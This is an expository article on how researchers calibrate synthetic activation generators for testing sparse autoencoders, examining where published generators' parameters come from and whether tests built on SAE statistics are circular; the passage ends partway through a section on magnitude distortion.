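# Calibrating synthetic test data from sparse autoencoder statistics, and whether the tests are circular

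## What are synthetic activations, and which numbers does a researcher have to choose?

Synthetic activations are lists of numbers that a researcher generates to stand in for the internal state of a neural network. Researchers use them mainly to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained to break a larger network's internal state into parts a person can understand. Nobody knows what the right parts are in a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's answer against them. Synthetic data allows this check because the researcher chooses the parts. The researcher has to decide how many parts there are, how often and how strongly each occurs, and which ones occur together. Some of these choices are based on what earlier SAEs seemed to find in real models, which raises the concern that the tests are circular.

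### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, the model has an activation vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it uses to compute the next layer's vector. The individual numbers, called neurons, seldom have a single clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

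One explanation is that the network usually represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and only rarely as single entries of the activation vector. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Most concepts are absent from most tokens, so nearly all the terms in the sum are zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The directions that generate the data are called the true features.

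In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that neurons respond to mixtures of features because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

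When features are crowded together, reading off one also picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A rule that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. This happens with probability p². The rule recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 0.99 when p is 1%. A linear formula recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Whether crowded features can be told apart therefore depends on how often each fires and how often they fire together, and anyone who builds artificial activations has to supply these statistics.

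### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list a, one entry per latent, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or active with a positive strength. Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix, which determines when it is active, and one column of the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents active on a sample.

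Training adjusts the matrices to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small. That alone would teach the SAE little, because a list of latents longer than x can hold a copy of x. The older remedy adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty), so every active latent increases the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty pushes all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. They use a TopK rule instead. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher can then set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. Among later designs, BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents over a batch but lets it vary between samples, JumpReLU learns a firing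 threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own.

The SAE's loss measures how well a few latents at a time rebuild the input, not whether they match the true features. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild the input is to find the directions the network uses, but they can't check this directly in a language model because its true features are unknown. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured indicator of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since relied on indirect tests, such as whether a second language model can predict from a short description when a latent will fire, or whether a few latents are enough to classify a text.

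These stand-ins are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them from the standard test suite and found that two, at some settings, gave lower scores the longer the SAE had trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding their directions or firing patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. A good score on such tests therefore doesn't show that the latents correspond to anything in the network.

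With synthetic data, the researcher knows the true directions and activations. Chanin even builds a "perfect oracle", an artificial SAE that holds the true directions and returns the true activations, and includes it among the SAEs on which he tests the stand-in measures. This works only for measures that need no language, since an artificial feature has no meaning to describe.

### The generator and its settings

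The generator is the linear representation hypothesis written as a recipe:

x = Σᵢ zᵢcᵢdᵢ + b

The sum runs over the N true features. For each feature, dᵢ is its direction (a vector of length one), zᵢ is 1 if it fires on this sample and 0 if it does not, and cᵢ is its magnitude, or how strongly it fires. The constant vector b shifts every sample by the same amount. Bricken and colleagues write the activations of a real model in nearly the same form, with the SAE's directions and activations in place of the true ones. An SAE tries to recover the features' directions and magnitudes from the activations. The generator and the method under test therefore share a large assumption, that activations are a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions, whatever numbers the researcher chooses.

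In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used a recipe of this kind to test whether an SAE finds true features. The SAE found them in data with twice as many features as dimensions, as long as the L1 penalty was within a fairly broad range. The same method gave such different results on a small language model that the researchers planned to change the toy data until it behaved like the model. This is calibration, which means setting a generator's parameters so that its data resemble real activations.

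What is there to set? Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on such a generator, give a fairly complete inventory.

The number of features and the number of dimensions come first. The directions are usually random, sometimes with a further step that nudges them apart, and the amount of overlap then follows from the two counts. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's calculation the overlap of a typical feature with its nearest neighbour grows only with the square root of the *logarithm* of the number of features, and falls with the square root of the number of dimensions. A researcher who is wrong about the feature count by a factor of a hundred has therefore not gone far wrong about interference. (The count matters in other ways, for instance in how many features an SAE of a given size must leave out.)

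Next, the researcher chooses a firing frequency pᵢ for each feature. The frequencies may all be equal, or a few features may fire often and most rarely. The frequencies sum to the true L0. The researcher also chooses a distribution of magnitudes for each feature, typically specified by a mean and a spread.

Correlations are harder to set because each pair of features has its own, and a generator with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. That is too many to set one at a time, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a random correlation matrix of a simple form. One number controls the strength of the correlations and another controls the complexity of their pattern. To sample features, they draw one normally distributed number per feature, with the correlations given by the matrix. Feature i fires if its number exceeds a threshold chosen so that a share pᵢ of draws exceed it.

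Finally, features can form a hierarchy. "Golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal", so some features should fire only when a more general one does. The generator arranges these features in trees and keeps a child inactive whenever its parent is inactive. The researcher chooses the number of trees, their depth, the number of children per parent, whether siblings can fire together, and whether a child fires more strongly when its parent does.

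*Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the open-source library SAELens, shows how to make most of these choices by setting arguments in a few lines of code, but deciding on the values is harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that, without access to a language model's true features, they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the degree of hierarchy or the amount of superposition.

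### One sample by hand

Take five features in three dimensions. The names are only there to make the example easier to follow.

| Feature | Direction | Firing frequency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plural noun | (1, 0, 0) | 40% | 0.25 |
| 2, past tense | (0, 1, 0) | 20% | 0.84 |
| 3, animal | (0, 0, 1) | 20% | 0.84 |
| 4, legal text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10% | 1.28 |
| 5, dog | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5% | 0.67 |

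The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the directions coincide. Some overlap is unavoidable with five directions in three dimensions, because a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that at least one pair has a cosine of at least 0.41 in absolute value. The pairs that overlap most in the table reach 0.8.

"Dog" is a child of "animal", so the generator sets it to zero whenever "animal" is inactive. To fire on 5% of all samples, "dog" has to fire on a quarter of the samples where "animal" is active. Its threshold is therefore low for such a rare feature, at 0.67, which a quarter of standard normal draws exceed.

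Now draw five independent normal numbers, say 0.9, −0.4, −0.1, 1.5 and 1.0. Features 1, 4 and 5 exceed their thresholds. But "animal" did not fire, so "dog" goes back to zero, and z = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Let the magnitudes have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the draws come out as 3 for "plural noun" and 5 for "legal text". With b = (0, 0, 1),

x = 3·(1, 0, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (6, 4, 1).

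The SAE receives only the vector (6, 4, 1). Subtracting b leaves (6, 4, 0), which measures 4 along the "past tense" direction even though that feature is inactive, an effect called interference. The vector (6, 4, 0) also equals exactly 6 times "plural noun" plus 4 times "past tense", a false account that uses two features, as the true one does. In this example the L1 penalty is lower for the true account, whose total activation is 3 + 5 = 8 against 6 + 4 = 10. A reconstruction loss with two latents allowed is the same for both.

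Only other samples can break the tie, so the answer depends on the statistics. An SAE with four latents for these five features has to omit one feature or blend two. The arrangement with the lowest loss depends on how often "legal text" fires, how strongly, and with which other features. Changing the 10% in the table may therefore change the best four latents.

### The scores

The oldest score needs no true features. Explained variance is the share of the data's variation that the reconstruction captures:

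1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E stands for the average over samples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

The other scores compare the SAE with the ground truth. Best-match cosine similarity finds the latent whose direction is closest to each true feature. This can overstate how well the SAE did, because one blurred latent can count as a match for two features. For example, a latent pointing along (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with "legal text" and 0.8 with "plural noun". The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by pairing latents and features one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then averaging the absolute cosine over the pairs. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, the average leaves out the unpaired features.

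A latent should match its feature's direction and also fire when that feature is active. To measure the second property, researchers pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest and treat the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was active. Recall (R) is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. For example, if the "animal" feature is active on 200 of 1,000 samples, 50 of them dogs, and the SAE's animal latent fires on every animal except the dogs, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.86.

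SAEs with the same explained variance can recover very different shares of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right L0. When features differed widely in how often they fired, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all from among the most frequent. When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. Only the firing frequencies changed between the two tests, and TopK's result depended heavily on them, so it matters how a researcher chooses them.

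Suppose the statistics come from an SAE trained on a language model, and its "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, the known failure called absorption. A researcher who reads the statistics off that SAE will record that "animal" fires on 15% of tokens, when the true rate is 20%, and that it never fires together with "dog", when it should always do so. A generator with these settings produces data in which "animal other than a dog" is a true feature. A second SAE trained on the data may well find that feature, fire at the right moments, and score close to 1. Its measured recall for "animal" would be perfect, because the mistake that cost the first SAE a quarter of its recall would now be part of the ground truth. When the generator's numbers come from SAEs, it is therefore unclear whether a good score shows that SAEs find the features of language models or only that they find the kind of feature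 SAEs tend to learn.

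## Where do the numbers in published generators come from?

The "animal" example assumes that a researcher copies each latent's measured frequency from an SAE into a generator. Nobody did this in five generators that appeared between 2022 and 2026. The researchers guessed most of the numbers, or chose them so that the data would take little compute to produce. But two groups took the general shape of their frequency law at least partly from SAE latents, and one took its ratio of features to dimensions from the sizes of the SAEs that people train.

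### The early generators

Researchers at Conjecture tested SAEs on artificial data before trying them on a language model, and they cite no SAE result for any of their settings. They put 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 5 active on average. To decide which features fire, they draw one normal number per feature, correlated according to a random covariance matrix, and replace each number with the share of the standard normal distribution below it. They shrink these shares exponentially along the list of features, so that later features fire less often, and rescale them to reach the average of 5. The features then fire with the resulting probabilities. Magnitudes come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

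This recipe correlates the features' firing probabilities. Once those probabilities are set, each feature fires independently, so the firings themselves are correlated only if the researcher draws a new normal vector for every data point. The description mentions "a single sample" from the normal distribution. If that means one draw for the whole dataset, features fire together no more often than chance predicts.

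The researchers wanted to imitate the "expected statistical properties of features in real neural data" but doubted that they had succeeded. When their plots for the language model came out differently, they suspected several possible causes, including that they had packed too few features into the space, had not tried different levels of correlation, and had let the frequencies decay too slowly. When a reader asked why all features should have magnitudes on the same scale, one of the researchers replied that there was "no principled reason for it".

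The project continued in early 2023 with a short set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, *Minor sparse coding update*. They now used eight features per dimension and replaced the exponential decay with a power law. Exponential decay reduces the frequency by the same factor at each step down the list, so features at the end of a long list almost never fire. A power law reduces it by the same factor only when the rank doubles, which leaves a much longer tail. The slides give no reason for the change. Sharkey and colleagues still listed whether the real distribution is a power law as a question for future work, along with what the correlations look like and what magnitudes features have.

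Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) went back to exponential decay in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. They also used 512 features in 256 dimensions, and gave feature j a probability proportional to 0.99^j, which makes the most common feature about 170 times as likely as the rarest. To create correlations, they divided the list into 12 groups of about 43 neighbouring features. For each data point, they picked one group at random and drew three features from it according to their probabilities.

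This grouping removes nearly all of the decay. If every group is equally likely, a group of rare features comes up as often as a group of common ones, and within a group the probabilities differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The number of active features is also unclear. The recipe produces three, but Marks and colleagues report 36 and train their SAEs with 36 active latents, which would fit if all 12 groups supplied three features each. The two readings give opposite correlations within a group. If one group is active, two of its features fire together about eight times as often as they would by chance. If all 12 are active, they fire together about a third less often than by chance, because each takes one of the group's three places.

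Marks and colleagues say that their data should have superposition and correlated features, as neural network activations do, and should be learnable by SAEs. The second requirement makes the generator depend on SAEs, even though none of its numbers come from one. A researcher who adjusts a generator until SAEs can learn its data has already excluded the data on which they would fail.

### A long tail from Gemma Scope

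Korznikov and colleagues draw their 3,200 directions uniformly at random from the unit sphere. In the harder of their two settings, each feature's firing frequency is log-uniform, which means it is ten raised to an exponent drawn uniformly between −5.5 and −1.2. Each tenfold range of frequencies within those limits therefore holds about the same number of features. For example, about as many features fire between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 samples as between once in 1,000 and once in 100.

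The average of a Log-Uniform variable between a and b is (b − a)/ln(b/a). Here this gives

(0.0631 − 0.0000032) / 9.90 ≈ 0.00637,

and 3,200 features at this average frequency make about 20.4 active features per sample. In the easier setting every feature fires with probability 0.00625, which gives exactly 20. But the 20 are made up very differently in the two cases. In the Log-Uniform setting, the 19% of features that fire on more than one sample in a hundred account for 84% of all firings. The 35% that fire on fewer than one sample in 10,000 account for about 0.15%.

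Korznikov and colleagues justify this setting by "the long-tailed activations found in practice" and cite *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 language models. These SAEs have over 30 million learned directions in total, which *Gemma Scope* calls latents to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use. Korznikov and colleagues blur this distinction when they treat a long tail among latents as a reason to give true features a long tail.

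The citation supports a long tail but does not determine the endpoints. The average firing frequency in an SAE is its L0 divided by its number of latents. The researcher chooses the number of latents and influences L0. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents, and released SAEs at several sparsity levels for each place in the model. At the same L0, the average latent in the smallest SAE fires 64 times as often as in the largest. The distribution of latent frequencies therefore depends on the SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues do not report fitting their endpoints to any SAE's distribution.

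The ratio of features to dimensions also comes from SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues object that earlier tests used only about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs in practice have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. They therefore use 32, the same ratio as in their experiments on real models. This makes sense if the aim is to test SAEs at the size people train, but the ratio is weak evidence of how many features a language model has, because researchers choose the number of latents before training.

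The magnitudes follow a Log-Normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.25, so the typical magnitude is 1. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, most magnitudes lie between 0.6 and 1.6. The paper gives no reason for this choice.

### How SynthSAEBench produces a sample

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give 16,384 features random directions in 768 dimensions, then push the directions slightly apart with 100 steps of gradient descent. They decide which features fire by thresholding correlated normal numbers. This method is a Gaussian copula, a standard way to make yes-or-no events depend on one another while each keeps its own frequency.

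The correlations come from a table F with one row of 25 numbers per feature, about 410,000 numbers in all. Each number is a normal draw multiplied by 0.1. The 25 is the rank of the correlation matrix and the 0.1 is its scale. For every sample the generator draws 25 normal numbers εⱼ that all features share, and one private normal number ηᵢ for each feature. It combines them as

gᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼεⱼ + √δᵢ · ηᵢ, where δᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ².

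The factor δᵢ brings the variance of gᵢ to 1. Each gᵢ is therefore a standard normal number, which the generator compares with the feature's threshold. Two features are correlated only through the shared numbers, and the correlation between gᵢ and gₖ is the sum of the products FᵢⱼFₖⱼ.

With these settings the correlations are mild. Each is a sum of 25 products of typical size 0.01 and random sign, so it is typically about 0.05 or −0.05. Two features that each fire on 1% of samples would fire together on 0.010% of samples if they were independent. A correlation of 0.05 between their normal numbers raises this to about 0.014%, and a correlation of −0.05 lowers it to about 0.007%.

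Stronger dependencies come from the hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and the remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. After the thresholds have produced a first list of firing features, the generator makes three changes to it:

1. It switches off every feature whose parent is inactive.
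2. Where several children of one parent are active, it keeps one at random and switches off the others.
3. It multiplies a child's magnitude by the parent's magnitude on this sample divided by the parent's mean magnitude, so that "dog" is strong when "animal" is strong.

Before the third change, magnitudes come from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. Its mean falls from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest. Each feature's standard deviation is drawn at random.

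The first two changes make the children fire less often, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the children's probabilities beforehand. They divide a child's probability by its parent's, which lets "dog" fire on a quarter of the samples with "animal". They then multiply by 1 plus the ratio of the siblings' summed frequencies to the parent's frequency, to make up for the firings the child loses to its siblings. They describe this compensation as approximate.

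The benchmark's own settings don't allow every feature to fire at its listed frequency. The listed frequencies start out inversely proportional to the square root of the rank and are then stretched linearly to run from 0.4 to 0.0005. This gives the 10th feature a listed frequency of about 12% of samples, the 100th 3.8% and the 1,000th 1.0%. If the trees fill up level by level in order of frequency, the four children of the 100th root each have a listed frequency of about 1.5%, or 6.0% together. But only one of them can fire at a time, and only when the root fires, so together they can't exceed 3.8%.

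Most parents in the benchmark have this problem. The listed frequencies add up to about 59 active features per sample, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 34. Applying their corrections and the rule of one child per parent lowers the expected total to about 34. The same calculation gives about 25 for the 4,096 most frequent features, which matches their documentation. The frequencies in the data therefore differ from those listed in the configuration, and the 8,192 features at the bottom of the trees fire on average about a third as often as listed.

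### Reasons for the SynthSAEBench settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 features as a compromise between size and speed. On one graphics processor, the generator produces about 600,000 samples a second with fewer than 1,000 features, 300,000 with 16,384, and 7,000 with a million.

With 768 dimensions, a typical feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have roughly the same overlap if it held a billion features. They call this a reasonable baseline but give no evidence for the figure of a billion.

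One target does come directly from a language model. The synthetic activation vectors have a mean length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, as in layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Anyone can measure these values without an SAE, but they only weakly constrain the generator's individual settings. Nearly perpendicular features combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so 34 active features of magnitude 4.8 give a length of √34 × 4.8 ≈ 28. Four times as many features at half the magnitude would give the same length. The standard deviation adds a second constraint, but many different settings of a generator with 16,384 features could still match both numbers.

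For the frequencies, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite three works to support their claim that concepts in natural data follow power laws. Piantadosi's 2014 review covers how often words occur in text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues assume that how often a network's skills are useful follows a power law, and they use this to explain why larger networks improve at a steady rate. Neither of these two works relies on SAE latents.

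The third work does. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, took the SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released and ranked their latents by how often they fire. A curve of the form

frequency ∝ 1 / (rank + β)^α

fitted the result closely, with an R² of 0.982, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For activations the size of GPT-2's, which also have 768 dimensions, he found α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8.

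SynthSAEBench uses the same kind of curve with a different exponent, 0.5. Between the 100th and the 10,000th feature, the frequency falls about 94-fold under Ayonrinde's fit and about 27-fold in the benchmark's configuration. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't explain the 0.5, which did not come from Ayonrinde's latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include correlations and hierarchy partly because language has both. Related concepts tend to occur together, and some concepts are kinds of others, as a golden retriever is a dog. The other reason is that SAEs are known to struggle with both properties. The researchers also wanted the benchmark to be large enough to "elicit realistic SAE training dynamics". These reasons don't determine specific values, such as a scale of 0.1 or 128 trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they don't know the right values, that both structures are simplified, and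 that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model.

They checked how much some of these guesses matter by varying the strength and rank of the correlations, the overall level of the firing frequencies, the spread of the magnitudes and the depth of the trees. The rank of the correlations made almost no difference, and the broad ordering of SAE designs stayed the same under all the changes. They did not vary the exponent of the frequency law.

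### How rare are the rarest features?

The frequency laws of the two 2026 generators differ most for rare features. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench has a listed frequency of one in 2,000 samples. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the lower limit is one in about 316,000, and just over half of the features are rarer than one in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training on 200 million samples. Over that many samples, the rarest SynthSAEBench feature fires about 100,000 times, while a feature at Korznikov and colleagues' lower limit would fire about 630 times.

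SAE latents are a poor guide to which is more realistic, because Ayonrinde's curve fits worst there. Between ranks 100 and 20,000 the R² is 0.996, but beyond rank 20,000 the latents depart considerably from the curve. Ayonrinde attributes this to training, in which a latent that seldom fires receives few updates, becomes less useful, and fires even less. He calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts, and he adds a term to the loss that brings such latents back into use.

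His explanation may be right, but the latents alone can't confirm it. Some latents may fire rarely because they represent rare features, in which case forcing them to fire more often would make the SAE less accurate. There may also be even rarer features that have no latent in the SAE, and counting latents would miss them.

### Borrowed shapes and fitted numbers

| Generator | Parameter | Value | Stated reason | Does the reason depend on an SAE? |
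|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Features and dimensions | 512 in 256 | More features than dimensions, as in superposition | No |
| | Frequencies | Exponential decay, 5 active | Expected properties of neural data | No |
| | Correlations | Random covariance matrix | Expected properties of neural data | No |
| | Magnitudes | Uniform, 0 to 1 | None | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Features and dimensions | 512 in 64 | None | No |
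| | Frequencies | Power law | None | No |
| Marks and colleagues | Frequencies | Exponential decay, factor 0.99 | Similar to real activations, and learnable by SAEs | Partly |
| | Correlations | 12 groups, 3 features from the active one | Similar to real activations, and learnable by SAEs | Partly |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | SAEs have 32 to 256 latents per dimension | Yes |
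| | Frequencies | Log-Uniform, 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2 | Long tail, citing Gemma Scope | Yes for the shape; no reason for the endpoints |
| | Magnitudes | Log-Normal (0, 0.25) | None | No |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Features | 16,384 | Sampling speed | No |
| | Dimensions | 768 | Overlap like that of a billion features in a 2B model | No |
| | Shape of the frequency law | Power law | Power laws in natural data | In one of three cited works |
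| | Exponent and range | 0.5; from 0.4 to 0.0005 | None | No |
| | Magnitudes | Means from 5.0 to 4.0 | None, but activation length matches Pythia-160m | No |
| | Correlations | Rank 25, scale 0.1 | Concepts occur together; SAEs struggle with this | Partly for including them; no reason for the values |
| | Hierarchy | 128 trees, 4 children per parent, 3 levels below the root | Concepts are nested; SAEs struggle with this | Partly for including it; no reason for the values |

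Two of the five generators take the shape of a frequency law at least partly from SAE latents, but none of the five fits the law's parameters to latents. The only number that comes from SAEs is Korznikov and colleagues' 32 features per dimension, which reflects how researchers build SAEs rather than what those SAEs found.

The difference affects which SAE errors can get into the data. If a researcher borrows only the shape of a curve, the artificial features don't correspond to particular latents and their correlations are random, so no feature can reproduce one latent's mistake, such as an "animal" latent that misses dogs. The generator can still reproduce an error in the whole curve, for example if SAEs make rare features look rarer than they are. Individual mistakes would carry over only if the researcher measured each latent's frequency, magnitude and co-occurrence with other latents,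 and assigned them all to a single artificial feature.

Ayonrinde fitted numbers to latents, but used them to train another SAE. He suggests running a trained SAE over 100 million tokens, fitting a power law to its firing counts, and using the result to decide how many tokens each latent of a new SAE may fire on. The new SAE's latents follow the power law because the training rule prescribes it, so they are not evidence that the model's features follow one.

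A latent-by-latent generator would not be hard to build, because the SynthSAEBench software accepts any list of firing probabilities and magnitudes, and an SAE's latents supply both. Researchers have come close by assembling artificial activations from the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2, but they were testing how GPT-2 would respond to those activations, not whether a second SAE could recover the latents used to build them.

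## How does a sparse autoencoder distort the statistics read from it?

A generator built latent by latent uses three statistics from an SAE: how often each latent fires, how strongly it fires, and which other latents fire with it. Training the SAE pushes all three away from the values of the true features. Several of these errors have a known cause and direction, but their size is harder to establish because it usually depends on quantities nobody can measure in a language model, such as the true number of active features.

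### Frequency

Suppose a latent stands for one true feature, which it detects with recall R and precision P. The samples on which both are active make up a share R of the feature's firings and a share P of the latent's firings. These are the same samples, so

true frequency × R = measured frequency × P,

and therefore

measured frequency = true frequency × R / P.

When a latent misses some of a feature's firings, the feature looks rarer than it is, and false alarms make it look more common. The measured frequency is the true frequency times the latent's recall, divided by its precision. If a feature fires on 10% of samples and its latent catches 60% of those firings with no false alarms, the measured frequency is 10% × 0.6 / 1 = 6%. If recall and precision are equal, the measured frequency is correct even if the latent fires on many of the wrong samples.

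A latent's F1 score doesn't determine the error in its frequency. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a Gemma Scope latent that fires on words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81. A latent with that score could have perfect precision and a recall of 0.68, which would make its measured frequency 32% too low, or perfect recall and a precision of 0.68, which would make it 47% too high.

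The researcher's choice of L0 affects which of the two errors is larger. For each letter of the alphabet, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise words starting with that letter. They then took the SAE latent most similar to each probe. These latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Some invented but plausible values show the effect on the measured frequency of a feature that fires on 4% of tokens. A latent from a low-L0 SAE, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.5, would give a frequency of 2.1%, while one from a high-L0 SAE, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, would give 7.2%.

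The firing frequencies of an SAE's latents always sum to the SAE's L0, whatever the true L0 is. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on an average sample, so the average feature fires on 22% of samples. When they trained an SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, its average latent could fire on only 10%.

A low L0 also changes what the latents represent. In a smaller toy model, each of five features fires on 40% of samples, and the first feature tends to fire together with each of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended not to fire with the others, the component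 was negative.

Training favours latents that mix in some of a companion's direction, because they can partly reconstruct the companion without using up another active latent. In the model with 50 features, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Correcting an L0 that started too low doesn't fully undo the damage. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to the correct 11 kept many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 and fell to 11 ended up with the right ones.

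Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect way to find the right L0 for a language model. They look for the L0 at which the average overlap between latents is lowest, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the toy model, this was the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classification with a few latents also worked best near 200. Many publicly shared SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is right, the latents in an SAE with an L0 of 50 fire a quarter as many times in total as the true features do.

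But the estimate is uncertain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their test is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one, because for some layers the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the earlier first-letter experiments, the latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those experiments used a different SAE design and tested one narrow kind of feature, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but a researcher would get quite different frequencies depending on which set they used to choose L0.

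The number of latents also affects the measured frequencies. In a wider SAE, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If the general feature fires on 4% of tokens and three quarters of these are lowercase, the two latents fire on 3% and 1%. Both are accurate for their narrower concepts, but a researcher who counts latents will find two rarer features instead of one. The frequency distribution of a wide SAE therefore contains more rare entries partly because of its width.

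SAEs also miss many features that really are rare. In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, all four SAE designs missed most of the features. These features fire independently and have similar magnitudes, so each feature's share of the variance is roughly its share of the firings. The rarest 35% account for so few firings that an SAE can ignore all of them and lose only about 0.15% of the explained variance, so training puts very little pressure on the SAE to learn them.

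Korznikov and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency than the other SAEs, but missed some of the most frequent ones. They attribute TopK's much higher recovery rate to its strict limit on the number of active latents, and doubt that the advantage carries over to language models. A researcher can still measure a frequency for each of the 3,200 latents in each SAE, but the list of frequencies doesn't show which ones belong to true features.

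Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost nothing even when all features fired equally often. SAEs trained on language models probably also miss features. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because they expect any SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They cite Anthropic's 2024 study *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which even very large SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared to miss features.

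### Magnitude

A latent's magnitude is meaningful only when the length of its decoder direction is fixed, because a ReLU latent can fire twice as strongly along a direction half as long and contribute the same to the reconstruction. Researchers usually set the length of every decoder direction to one, and the following examples assume this.

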